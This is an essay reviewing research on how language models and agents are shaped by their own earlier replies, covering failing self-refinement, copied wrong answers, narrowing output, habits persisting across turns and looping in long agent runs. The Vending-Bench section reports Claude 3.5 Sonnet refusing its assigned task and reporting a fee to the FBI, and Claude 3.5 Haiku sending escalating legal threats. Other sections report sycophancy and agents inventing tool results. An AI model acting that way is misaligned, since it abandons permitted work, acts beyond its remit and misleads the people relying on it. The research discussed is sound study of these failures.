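Many systems have a model improve its own answer several times. Cheng and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-20B, giving it its latest solution, correct or not, as the draft for the next round. Average accuracy over 16 chains gradually declined. When they instead had the model make independent attempts and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

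Voting accounts for some of the gap between these two curves. If three independent attempts are each right 60% of the time, their majority answer is right 65% of the time, even though no single attempt has improved. The refined answers, however, became less accurate than the model's first attempts, which is the evidence that refinement did harm.

A small calculation shows how this can happen even when correct drafts are a help. Let a be the chance of a right answer after a right draft, and b the chance after a wrong one. If a share x of the drafts is right, the share of right answers in the next round is

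ax + b(1 − x),

and over many rounds it settles at b/(1 − a + b). Suppose the model starts at 0.52 and b is 0.175, the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B solved AIME problems after a wrong draft. If a is 0.8 (an invented figure), accuracy goes from 0.52 to 0.50 to 0.49 and settles near 0.47. The model spoils one right answer in five and repairs too few wrong ones to make up for it. If b were 0.3, accuracy would climb to 0.6. The calculation treats all problems as equally hard, which they are not, but it shows that refinement can go either way depending on how often the model recovers from a bad draft.

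This experiment is the closest in *Contextual Drag* to an agent working on its own output. It covers only one model, which Cheng and colleagues picked because wrong drafts reduced its performance so much. Other models' performance may therefore stay the same or improve.

### Why reasoning helped in one study and not in the other

Both studies tested Qwen3 in its thinking mode. In one study, a history in which every total was wrong did not affect it, but in the other, one wrong draft cut Qwen3-32B's score on the AIME problems from 65% to 41%. The two experiments differ in several ways.

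| | Sinha and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Adding one known number per turn | Problems that strong models sometimes fail |
| Type of error | A wrong number | A written solution with a wrong answer |
| Place in the context | The model's own earlier replies | The user's prompt, as a draft to check |
| Source of the error | The experimenters | Selected open models, sometimes the one under test |

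The most likely explanation is that reasoning protects a model less when it has to engage with its earlier output than when it can work out the answer without it. Qwen3's reasoning did not mention the earlier wrong totals, which contained no argument that a model could follow. When the earlier output was a wrong solution, the prompt made the model read it, and the solution offered an approach to the problem. The problems were also hard enough that a model might have no better approach of its own.

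Nobody has tested this directly. A test could show the models in the harder task only the wrong final answer, without the steps that led to it, or fill the running-sum history with fully worked wrong additions. Sinha's experiment with Gemma 3 resembles the second test, and the errors harmed performance there, but Gemma 3 was only told to think step by step, whereas Qwen3 was trained to use its thinking mode. An agent's history is probably more like the drafts than the bare totals, since it is full of explanations and code that the agent must read to continue.

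Cheng and colleagues took their drafts from the three open models that did best on each task, to make sure the mistakes were realistic. GPT-OSS-20B was never one of the three. On AIME 2024, the drafts came from Qwen3-32B and two Nemotron models, so the fall from 51.9% to 17.5% shows the effect of other models' mistakes on GPT-OSS-20B. The main results of both studies are therefore about errors in the context in general, and don't show whether a model's own errors are worse for it than anyone else's.

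### Conversations and working agents

In ordinary use, a model often answers before it has all the facts. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by cutting complete instructions into pieces and having a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. One example asks how long a boy needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will say three hours. The right answer is five, because he gains only 12 an hour.

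Across 15 models and six tasks, average performance fell from 90% when the models got the whole instruction at once to 65% in conversation. The paper's abstract reports an average drop of 39%, which doesn't match these two averages. Performance fell even in two-turn conversations. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best conversations were only a little worse than its best single answers, but its worst conversations were far worse than its best.

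Laban and Hayashi report that the models made assumptions early, proposed full solutions too soon and then relied too heavily on them. That would mean earlier output harmed later output. But the conversations also differ from the single instructions because the facts arrive late and scattered over several messages. To control for the rewording, the study also gave the models all the pieces as a list in one message. This doesn't isolate the effect of the early answers. A test of that effect would need conversations with the same pieces in the same order, but with the model's wrong attempts removed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame a failure to understand what the user wants, and say that a method aimed at this gap recovers much of the lost performance. Both explanations could be partly right, because a model that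 has misjudged the request will also write a wrong first answer.

Nam and colleagues kept the question the same and varied only the number of wrong answers in the assistant's earlier turns. Going from one repeated mistake to five lowered performance by at least another 14%. Their measure includes cases where the model repeated the wrong answer, so it combines copying with the subtler damage that the running sum isolates.

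The evidence is weaker for agents carrying out tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched a published collection of failed runs, each with an annotator's explanation of the failure, for cases where earlier mistakes seemed to have led to later ones. They estimated that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores). Their search partly looked for agents that repeated their mistakes, which would also pick up plain copying, and they note that judging whether a single step is correct on these tasks is subjective. The annotators also had only the finished transcripts, so they couldn't test whether an agent would have made the later mistakes without the earlier ones in its context. In one WebShop run, for example, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results,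 and it might have done the same from a clean context.

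## How a model imitates its own earlier answers, right or wrong

An agent's history can narrow its next step even when nothing in it is wrong. Suppose a coding agent correctly fixes three bugs in a row by adding a check for missing values. The fourth bug has a different cause, but the agent adds the same check again. One explanation is that the model takes its own past turns as examples of what to write next. This also covers self-conditioning, in which errors lead to more errors.

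### Past turns as unintended examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a model will probably continue with "maison" without being told to translate into French. Researchers call a prompt like this, with a few worked examples, a few-shot prompt. Tom Brown and colleagues made in-context learning widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's early large model GPT-3.

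An agent's history resembles a few-shot prompt, because each turn pairs an observation with an action. But the person who writes a few-shot prompt chooses good examples, while nobody has checked the agent's actions. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that models still treat these pairs as demonstrations, and they call the result conversational inertia. They also cite research by Sewon Min and colleagues, which suggests that models imitate the surface pattern of examples more than they learn from the meaning. If so, a model would follow a bad example about as readily as a good one.

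### Attention to earlier replies

Wan and colleagues looked for signs of imitation in the attention weights of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models played text-based games, shopped on a simulated website and did simulated household chores. Plots of the weights show diagonal lines because each token in a new reply attends unusually strongly to tokens near the same position in each earlier reply.

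Induction heads would produce such lines whenever a model repeats itself, because they attend to the token that came next in the earlier copy. But the lines also appeared when the replies differed, which a shared layout could explain. If every reply consists of a thought and then an action, a model writing the action may attend to earlier actions only to match their format.

As the history grew, the model's attention to its earlier replies rose steadily, its attention to the instructions fell, and its attention to the observations stayed about the same. The longer context doesn't fully explain the rise, because each turn adds an observation as well as a reply.

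The averages are less striking than the plots. Qwen3-8B placed about 9% of its attention on the assistant's text and about 2% within five tokens of the diagonal. That band covers eleven tokens, or 22% of a fifty-token reply, so attention spread evenly over a reply of that length would give about the same figures. Without knowing how long the replies were, we can't tell from these figures whether attention was concentrated near the diagonal. Qwen3-8B had more diagonal attention than Llama and repeated its last action more often, in 22% of steps against 17% in a maze and 28% against 6% in a crafting game. This fits the theory, but other differences between the two models could also explain it.

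Attention patterns alone can't prove that imitation causes the repetition. Later layers may ignore the information that a head picks up. The repetition could also cause the attention pattern, since a model that is stuck for some other reason will write replies that line up. Wan and colleagues also averaged all the heads in the final layer, which mixes any heads that copy with heads that do something else. They don't claim to have settled the cause, but they report that a training method designed to reduce inertia lowered diagonal attention more than other attention to earlier replies, and also raised scores. The training could have changed both independently. A direct test would be to block attention to the matching positions and see whether the repetition stops.

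Their maze experiment comes closer to a causal test because it changes the history. An agent always started from the same position with the same goal, but its context contained one of two invented openings. The good opening was a direct path to that position (left, left, up, up), and the bad one went back and forth (right, left, right, left). Over 64 episodes of up to 60 steps, agents did far worse after the bad opening.

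The effect lasted even when the agent could see only its last six turns. The four invented moves soon dropped out of view, yet the agent scored just 3.1 after the bad opening, compared with 32.8 when the harness periodically cleared most of the history. The agent's own moves had by then filled the context and probably kept the pattern going. However, the good opening also described more of the maze, which might have helped the agent regardless of any imitation.

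### Repeating a wrong answer

Nam and colleagues test imitation more broadly, with ten models and ten tasks. Three models are commercial (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and seven are open, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks are programming, spatial reasoning, controversial claims, open-ended requests and six multiple-choice tests.

In the assistant version of each test, the context contained the question and an answer in the assistant's turn, repeated up to ten times with no comment on the answers, and then the question once more. In the user version, the user asked the question once and added "I think the correct answer is", followed by the answer. For programming and spatial reasoning, the inserted mistake was usually the one the model made most often on its own. For multiple-choice questions, it was a wrong option picked at random.

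The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 43 spatial problems about shapes and their intersections.

| Model | Nothing inserted | Wrong answer from the assistant, twice | Wrong answer from the user, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6 | 79.3 | 68.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9 | 38.1 | 41.3 |

Nam and colleagues summarise these results as average relative losses of 37% and 39%, but the losses vary widely between models. GPT-4.1 lost almost two thirds of its correct answers after the assistant's mistakes, while Sonnet lost 6%.

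Accuracy on programming problems fell by 36% on average after five wrong programs from the assistant and by 45% after one from the user. Each model's test used 50 problems that it had failed at its first attempt, so the drops apply to problems at or beyond the limit of its ability and can't be compared between models.

The open models lost more accuracy as mistakes were repeated. Qwen3-4B's average on the six multiple-choice tests fell from 65% to 59% after one inserted mistake and to 49% after five. Its score barely moved on ARC, a set of school science questions, going from 97% to 95%, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 41% to 15%, which is worse than guessing among the four options.

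A model can do worse than guessing if it favours the inserted wrong answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a model that chose at random among the three wrong options would match the inserted mistake in a third of its errors. After two copies of the mistake, the open models matched it in 45% to 87% of their errors, and after ten copies in 75% to 99%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from copying that answer. The multiple-choice results are less informative about the subtler effect in which a history of mistakes leads to different ones.

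This narrowing was almost the same whether the repeated answer was right or wrong. Nam and colleagues measured the entropy of the answers to 50 four-option GPQA questions, for which the maximum is 2 bits. These are the averages over the seven open models.

| Copies of the answer in the assistant's turns | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correct answer | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

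If the models had been checking the earlier answers, correct ones should have narrowed their choices much more than wrong ones.

Gemini and Sonnet resisted an inserted mistake better on questions they could answer by themselves. After two copies of the mistake, the correlation between accuracy on a question with and without it was 0.73 for Gemini and 0.52 for Sonnet, and both models mostly kept the answers to questions they reliably answered correctly without it. The correlation was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1, and it was also weak for most of the small models after many copies. Nam and colleagues say that initial competence has little to do with resistance because the correlation was weak, which is true of GPT-4.1 and most of the small models but not of Gemini or Sonnet.

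### Narrowing when the earlier answer is good

A programming problem can have many correct solutions, so even a correct example can make a model's answers less varied. Nam and colleagues rewrote a solution to each of five problems to use a different strategy. They then inserted the rewritten solution into the model's context and asked for 50 new programs.

From a clean context, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13, 3, 27, 45 and 8 different programs for the five problems. After five copies of the inserted solution, it wrote 1, 1, 1, 4 and 16. Its use of the inserted strategies rose from none of 250 attempts to 213. GPT-4.1 used them in 51 attempts, 50 of them on a single problem. Gemini's total hardly changed, from 36 to 40.

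Sonnet did more than copy text. One of the inserted solutions, as the paper prints it, calls a function that it never defines. In the example that Nam and colleagues show, Sonnet kept the strategy and most of the layout but corrected the call. Less variety also did not always mean lower quality. One problem asks for the largest product that results from adding 1 to one digit in a list. Sonnet's original program tried every digit, while the inserted one added 1 to the smallest digit, which is simpler and always works. The test shows that a correct example can redirect a model, but five problems are too few to show how often that does harm.

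For open-ended requests, Nam and colleagues drew 50 replies from a model, picked one at random and put it back into the context. One set of requests came from PRISM, a dataset of real users' questions that is unrelated to the paper of that name. The table gives the average number of different replies out of 50.

| Model | Nothing inserted | Two copies from the assistant | Five copies from the assistant | One from the user |
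|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 17.8 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 33.8 | 7.9 | 28.1 |

One user asked whether people would buy a pill that gives them a flat stomach in three days. Gemini's first replies all differed in wording, though most had much the same meaning. After five copies of one reply, 44 of its 50 new replies were identical.

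These counts treat replies as the same only if they match exactly, so they don't separate changes in wording from changes in content. Gemini's replies also became much more alike in meaning, with embedding similarity rising from 0.85 to 0.98. GPT-4.1's similarity barely rose after five copies from the assistant (0.88 to 0.89). After one suggestion from the user, it reached 0.92 even though the number of different replies hardly fell, so GPT-4.1 was evidently still varying its wording while the content converged.

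Gemini did not follow the inserted strategies in code but repeated its own replies to open-ended questions almost word for word, so how much a model imitates its earlier output depends on the task as well as the model. Five identical copies would also trigger the simple repetition effect that Xu and colleagues measured. An agent's past turns are rarely identical, so the narrowing may be weaker in a real history.

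### Does it matter who wrote the answer?

Nam and colleagues base their strongest claim about authorship on a test with 56 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their employees. Each model answered each question 50 times and chose its less common answer less than 5% of the time. The researchers then inserted that less common answer into the conversation. The models switched to it in 28% of replies when it was presented as the assistant's earlier answer, and in 18% when the user supported it. The researchers conclude that models can follow their supposed earlier replies even more than they follow the user.

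The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the two versions differ in more than the speaker. The assistant gave the opposing answer twice, as a bare "Y" or "N", the form the model had to produce. The user stated it once, in a sentence beginning "I strongly believe". Repetition and format could explain the whole difference. The difference also varied between models, at 21% against 20% for GPT-4.1, 40% against 25% for Sonnet and 23% against 9% for Gemini.

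Three separate questions are involved, and each needs its own comparison.

| Possible influence | Comparison needed | What Nam and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of an answer | The same question with and without it | Yes, in every task |
| The role label | The same text, equally often, marked as the assistant's or the user's | Only together with differences in wording and usually in repetition |
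| Real authorship | The same label on text by this model and by another writer | Not within any task |

The multiple-choice tests come closest to isolating the effect of the label, because they include a version in which the assistant makes the mistake only once. In that version, the user's mistake lowered scores more on average in all three models tested. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 48% after the assistant's mistake and 28% after the user's. On GPQA-Diamond, though, Qwen3-4B scored lower after the assistant's mistake (22%) than after the user's (36%). The wording still differed between the two conditions, but these results don't support a general rule that models rely more on the assistant's turns.

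In the experiments, randomly chosen wrong options lowered accuracy even though the model hadn't written them, so the effect doesn't require the model to be the real author. It is still unknown whether a model's own text has a stronger effect.

A model sees only the role labels and the text, so who actually wrote an answer can affect the model only through the text itself. A model tends to give its own text a high probability, and Xu and colleagues found that repetition raises a sentence's probability faster when that probability is already high. This finding and the results in *Thought Branches* give reason to expect that a model's own answers affect it differently from answers written by others. The missing experiment would put equally good answers from several models under the same label, the same number of times.

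### Is it reasonable to give the same answer again?

When someone asks an open-ended question six times, repeating the answer is sensible, because they may be checking that it is stable. The conversation also sets a pattern in which the same question gets the same reply. Gemini's fall from 49.4 different replies to 7.9 therefore doesn't show that it had lost the ability to give others. Asking for a new idea each time would test whether it had.

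The objection is weaker when the earlier answer is wrong, because a user who wants a consistent answer presumably also wants a correct one. The prompts for spatial reasoning told the models to think critically. Some other tests encourage repetition more openly. In one from *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), the inserted assistant turn gives a wrong number and attributes it to a "checked calculation", and the user then asks for the final answer. A model that repeats the number may be accepting the claim that the calculation was checked, rather than imitating itself.

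Nam and colleagues also had three small models answer the same question three times in a row, with their own real answers in the context and no feedback. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 43% on the first attempt to 54% by the third for Qwen3-4B, and from 29% to 37% for Qwen2.5-3B. It is unclear whether a correct answer on any attempt counts as a success. Either way, the models must have corrected some wrong answers, so they did not always repeat their own mistakes.

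A fairer test uses conversations in which the user has a reason to keep talking, as with Laban and Hayashi's divided instructions, where every message adds a fact and changes the right reply. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used these instructions to make the comparison that the original study lacked. They took 2,973 finished conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". They kept the user's messages the same and had the model write its final reply again.

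Scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, where the gain happened to be larger, a single "Acknowledged" raised the score by 0.069, and repeating the word to match the length of the original reply raised it by 0.068. The harm therefore came from the content of the earlier replies, not their length. But the harm was small. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, scores fell by 25 points out of 100 in conversation, and although they tested other models, the models' own replies seem unlikely to account for most of that drop.

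An effect that is small on average can still be large in a few places. Li and colleagues picked 237 conversations that had gone badly even though the model did well when given the complete instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. That figure overstates how often a single reply caused the failure. Many of the tasks are scored as pass or fail, so a failed conversation could only stay the same or improve, and each had about six chances to improve.

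Similarly, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models often do about as well without their past replies in the context. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) makes a stronger claim, written as an inequality, that a correct reply is on average less likely when the model can see its earlier replies. Li's results agree with the direction of that inequality, but the average effect is too small to predict what will happen in any one conversation.

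### Habits that last across different questions

An agent seldom faces the same question twice, so it matters whether a behaviour persists when the question changes. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) studied three such behaviours: refusing to answer, giving false information, and sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of model and dataset, and ordered the questions so that consecutive ones were similar.

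Each turn either shows the behaviour (+) or doesn't (−). The measure adds the two probabilities of staying the same:

S = P(+ | +) + P(− | −).

Since P(− | −) = 1 − P(+ | −), S − 1 equals P(+ | +) − P(+ | −), which is how much the previous turn changes the probability of +. If it has no effect, S = 1. On one set of harmful requests, the three open models refused 89% of the time after a refusal and 30% of the time after an answer, so S = 1.59. For false answers to factual questions, S was only about 1.12. For sycophancy, it was 1.14 when the user had proposed a wrong answer and 1.33 when the user had proposed a right one.

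Similar questions could produce these figures without any influence from the history. If three requests in a row are about making weapons, a model may refuse all three, but it would also have refused each one in a clean context. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, much of the persistence disappeared. They take this to mean that habits carry over only in a coherent conversation, but shuffling would also have reduced the persistence if it came from similar questions being asked in a row.

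A further test on Llama-3.1-8B helps to separate the two by holding the question fixed and comparing cases where the model had just shown the behaviour with cases where it hadn't. S ranged from 1.03 to 1.20 across the six datasets. For the harmful requests that averaged 1.59 in the main experiment, it was 1.05. Part of the effect remains, so the previous turn does seem to matter, but probably less than the main figures suggest.

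Simhi and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. They averaged a model's internal states over the turns with a behaviour and over the turns without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was largest for refusal, at 34 to 67 degrees, and it correlated with S at 0.78 across models and datasets. They describe a large angle as a trap that makes it hard for the model to move from one behaviour to the other. But when they shuffled the questions, the persistence mostly went away while the angles stayed about the same. A large angle may show that the model clearly distinguishes refusing from answering, but it isn't enough to keep the model doing either.

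The main experiment gave similar results for two commercial models, though it left out refusals for them. S ranged from 1.02 to 1.23 for GPT-5 and from 0.99 to 1.40 for Claude Opus 4.5, with the highest values for sycophancy. Neither model was given the fixed-question test, so the similarity of neighbouring questions may explain much of their persistence too.

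## What happens in long runs with little outside input

In Simhi's conversations, every turn included a new question, but an agent working alone may go for hundreds of steps without one. Its own text then makes up a growing share of what it reads, so if models tend to continue or imitate that text, repetition should be worst in long unattended runs.

### When the context is mostly the model's own

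One way to measure this is the share of the context's tokens that the model wrote itself. Suppose the instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and at each step the agent writes 200 tokens and gets back a result of 50. After n steps, the share is

200n / (1,000 + 250n),

which is 16% after one step, 57% after ten and 77% after a hundred. It can never pass 80%. With results of 600 tokens, it can never pass 25%.

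The share doesn't measure how informative the results are. A result o carries −log₂ p(o | h) bits of information, where p(o | h) is the probability that someone who knows the history h would give to o before seeing it. A test that could fail in any of eight equally likely ways provides 3 bits. An error message that was 99% certain to come back provides about 0.01 bits, even if it fills three screens. The model's own output dominates a context when the model wrote most of the text and the rest provides little information.

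The coding agent with the failing test could get varied results, repetitive results or none. If each edit makes a different test fail, the results keep leading it to new parts of the code. If every edit produces the same error, the context grows but the results add almost nothing after the first few. If the agent gets no results and reads only its own last message, nothing from outside can contradict a wrong assumption.

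Nobody knows the exact probability of a result in practice, so Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a simpler rule in *DeLoop*. A step adds no information if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and gets exactly the same result. They call this a loop. A repeated call that returns something new, such as a status check showing that a server has finished its job, doesn't count.

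### Two models with nothing to talk about

In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) had two base models continue each other's text with almost no outside input. Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) received a seed sentence and continued it with at most 50 tokens. Llama 2 (13 billion) read only that continuation and wrote the next one, and they alternated like this for 50 steps. The models had no instructions and sampled at temperature 0.7. The 50 seeds came from novels, news reports, scientific papers, Wikipedia and a list written by GPT-4o.

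The researchers read the 50 conversations and judged that 35 fell into repetition. One started with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops and ended with "I like to go to the local grocery store", followed by similar sentences about a pharmacy, a post office and a library. Some conversations began to repeat early and others only near the end. A constant chance of about 2.4% per step would produce a similar pattern, in which 70% of conversations get stuck in repetition within 50 steps, at widely scattered points.

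Maiti and colleagues measured the distance between each output and the next in four ways:

- Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity of the two embeddings, so it falls when the meaning stays the same.
- Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of distinct tokens the outputs share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in both together. "I like to go to the local bank" and the same sentence with "library" share six of eight words, so the distance is 0.25.
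- BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures the overlap in short phrases. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.
- The last measure tracks changes in coherence, estimated from how often pairs of words occur together.

A conversation counted as converged when the distance stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Cosine distance gave the clearest signal, while coherence sometimes fluctuated first. The researchers chose the cutoffs to match their manual labels, so the automatic method doesn't independently confirm the figure of 35.

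Poor planning, misread screens and long contexts can't explain how a coherent conversation turned into a loop, because the models had no task to plan and no screen to read, and each read at most about 50 tokens. The weights didn't change either, so apart from chance in the sampling, only the text the models wrote can have caused it.

But this differs somewhat from an agent reading its own history. A model saw its own words only if the other model copied them, and neither had a record showing that a phrase had already come up ten times. The 50-token limit also cut sentences off halfway, and a base model that receives half a list will continue it. The experiment shows that model-written text can get two base models stuck in repetition without any long record, but not how an instruction-trained agent with a full history would behave.

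### One model left to itself

*What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* describes informal trials from December 2025 in which single models ran for 30 steps with no new input. Its author, Strix, is an agent that Tim Kellogg built on Claude Opus 4.5. In the first trial, GPT-4o-mini started from an open-ended prompt to follow its curiosity. It kept proposing topics to explore without exploring any of them, and 47% of the run counted as collapsed.

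Adding a persona to the context lowered this to 34%. In the next trial, two other personas, one 651 lines long and the other four, gave rates of 47% to 49%, about the same as with no persona, so the first improvement may have been chance.

The post also claims that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, resist collapse better than dense models, which use all of it. In its main comparison, consecutive outputs from a dense 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had a similarity of 0.89, against 0.24 for a mixture-of-experts Qwen model. But the two models also differ in size and training. The follow-up, *Collapse Dynamics* (2026), gives results that don't fit the claim:

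| Model | Runs | Average share of the run that collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 3 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 3 | 49% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1 | 0% |
| Ministral-3B | 3 | Between 0% and 65% in single runs |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 61% |

Gemma-3-4B didn't collapse in its one run, and Qwen3-8B didn't collapse with thinking on, even though both models are dense. The effect of thinking agrees with Sinha's running-sum results, but the evidence for it comes from six runs. Ministral-3B's results varied widely across runs, so a single run can establish little.

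The trials also lack a comparison with replies from new sessions. A stretch counts as collapsed when the similarity between consecutive replies stays above 0.9 for at least three messages. A model that always answers an open-ended prompt with nearly the same list would meet this criterion even if each reply came from a new session. It's also hard to say what the models should have done instead, since the first prompt told GPT-4o-mini that there was no wrong answer.

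### A vending machine and the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent a task with a clear goal, running a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It e-mailed suppliers and instructed a sub-agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. Another model generated the suppliers' replies. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages. At each step the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes elsewhere.

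Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it sold nothing in its worst run, and every model had runs that went off course.

The failures usually began when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's e-mail. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because the goods weren't there yet. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Whenever it replied without using a tool, the harness sent the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." Sonnet repeatedly refused, in increasingly strange language, and its final message was empty.

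Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then e-mailed the supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Each e-mail took the previous threat a little further instead of copying it.

o3-mini's worst run is the closest match to history-driven collapse. After a similar misunderstanding about a delivery, the model began writing that it would use the tool for moving to the next day, but didn't call it. Each time, the harness sent the same standard reply, and the model wrote nearly the same sentence again. This went on for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended. At roughly 30 tokens each, the 650 exchanges come to nearly 20,000 tokens, about two thirds of what the model could see, and the model wrote most of them itself.

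The loop also cut off outside information that might have ended it. Only tool calls move the simulated clock, so when the agent stops making them, no new day begins and no sales report or e-mail arrives.

An agent could still recover. At message 245, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared that its business had failed, and it spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful. It then began to write a story about itself, in which the agent checks its inbox. It worked out from the date of an e-mail that its goods had been delivered, then restocked the machine and sold a few items.

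### What could explain the vending-machine failures

Backlund and Petersson tested whether long inputs alone could explain why sales stopped. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average day on which the 30,000-token window filled up. Sonnet's sales lasted until day 102 on average, long after its window filled on day 51, while Haiku's stopped on day 8, before its window was full.

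This is good evidence that a growing context isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out the model's own output as a cause. A full context window stays the same length while its contents change. As an agent gets stuck, old delivery notices and sales figures drop out, and more of its own complaints and standard replies replace them.

In another test, which compared context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. This would be expected if a model's old output harms its performance, since a larger window holds more of that output. But models also tend to use long inputs poorly regardless of who wrote them, and each setting had only five runs, with highly variable results.

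Poor understanding of the delivery schedule explains how the failures began, but not why o3-mini could no longer call a tool it had used correctly earlier in the same run. Lost memory might explain this, because the correct calls would eventually have dropped out of the context window. The harness also contributed by not reporting that the model's message contained no valid call.

The frozen-state test would distinguish between these explanations. An experimenter could restore the simulation at the start of the loop, delete the failed exchanges and see whether o3-mini calls the tool. Backlund and Petersson didn't try this, so history-driven collapse is a strong candidate explanation for the run but hasn't been demonstrated.

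*Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" to mean a change from coherent but wrong behaviour to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It detects meltdowns from the entropy of the agent's tool calls within a sliding window. This method would have little to measure in o3-mini's run, because the model had stopped making tool calls.

### Gemini plays Pokémon

In March 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang connected Gemini 2.5 Pro to the game Pokémon Blue and broadcast its play. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, the agent finished the game after 813 hours, during which Zhang changed the harness whenever problems arose. A second run, during which the harness stayed the same, took 406.5 hours.

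The technical report mentions that when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. It calls this observation anecdotal and gives no counts. Unlike o3-mini in its loop, this agent received new information on every turn, so a lack of outside input can't explain the repetition.

Misread images probably weren't the main problem. The model had trouble reading the Game Boy screen, but the harness also supplied information from the game's memory as text, and the agent did about as well when Zhang removed the images for part of the game.

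The length of the context doesn't fully explain the repetition either. The agent could call on separate copies of the model for particular puzzles. One of these, the pathfinder, often worked with contexts of more than 100,000 tokens and still found routes of up to 50 moves, or 150 in extreme cases. The same model could plan in a long context when the problem was well defined. This makes the record of past play a more likely cause, but finding a way through a maze is also a clearer task than deciding what to do next in an adventure game.

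Lost memory is harder to rule out as a cause. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the harness, which replaced the list of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. If a summary left out a dead end, the agent had no reason to avoid returning to it. The harness also had measures that might have reduced repetition, including an instruction to explore and a second copy of Gemini that criticised the agent's play every 25 turns.

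The Pokémon agent's behaviour resembles history-driven collapse, but the evidence is too weak to establish it. Testing this would be fairly easy, since game emulators can save and restore an exact position. An experimenter could run the agent from the same saved position twice, once with its long history and once with a short, accurate account of the game so far, and compare its next moves.

### How often newer agents loop

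The Pokémon and Vending-Bench results come from 2024 and 2025 models. Chen and colleagues measured loops in newer Gemini models and older open ones. Their main test, CodeGym, turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one example, the agent searches a grid for online servers and marks each one it has visited. The agents had at most 30 rounds per task.

The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one loop. In one condition the agent saw its full history, and in the other the harness replaced older steps with a summary.

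| Model | Full history | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1 | 61.9 |

The Gemini figures cover only tasks long enough for the harness to make a summary. Over all 300 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3% of runs with its full history and 34.3% with summaries. Each Gemini figure comes from a single pass through the tasks.

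A single repeated call is enough for a run to count towards these rates, so they don't show that a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's longer runs got stuck. With the full history, loops made up 6.6% of Qwen3-8B's actions. The harness also summarised Gemini's history once it passed 1,400 tokens and the open models' history at 4,096, both far below the limits of working agents.

Runs with loops failed more often. Under summarisation, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs with loops and 12% of runs without them. But a difficult task can cause both the loop and the failure, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm the loops did.

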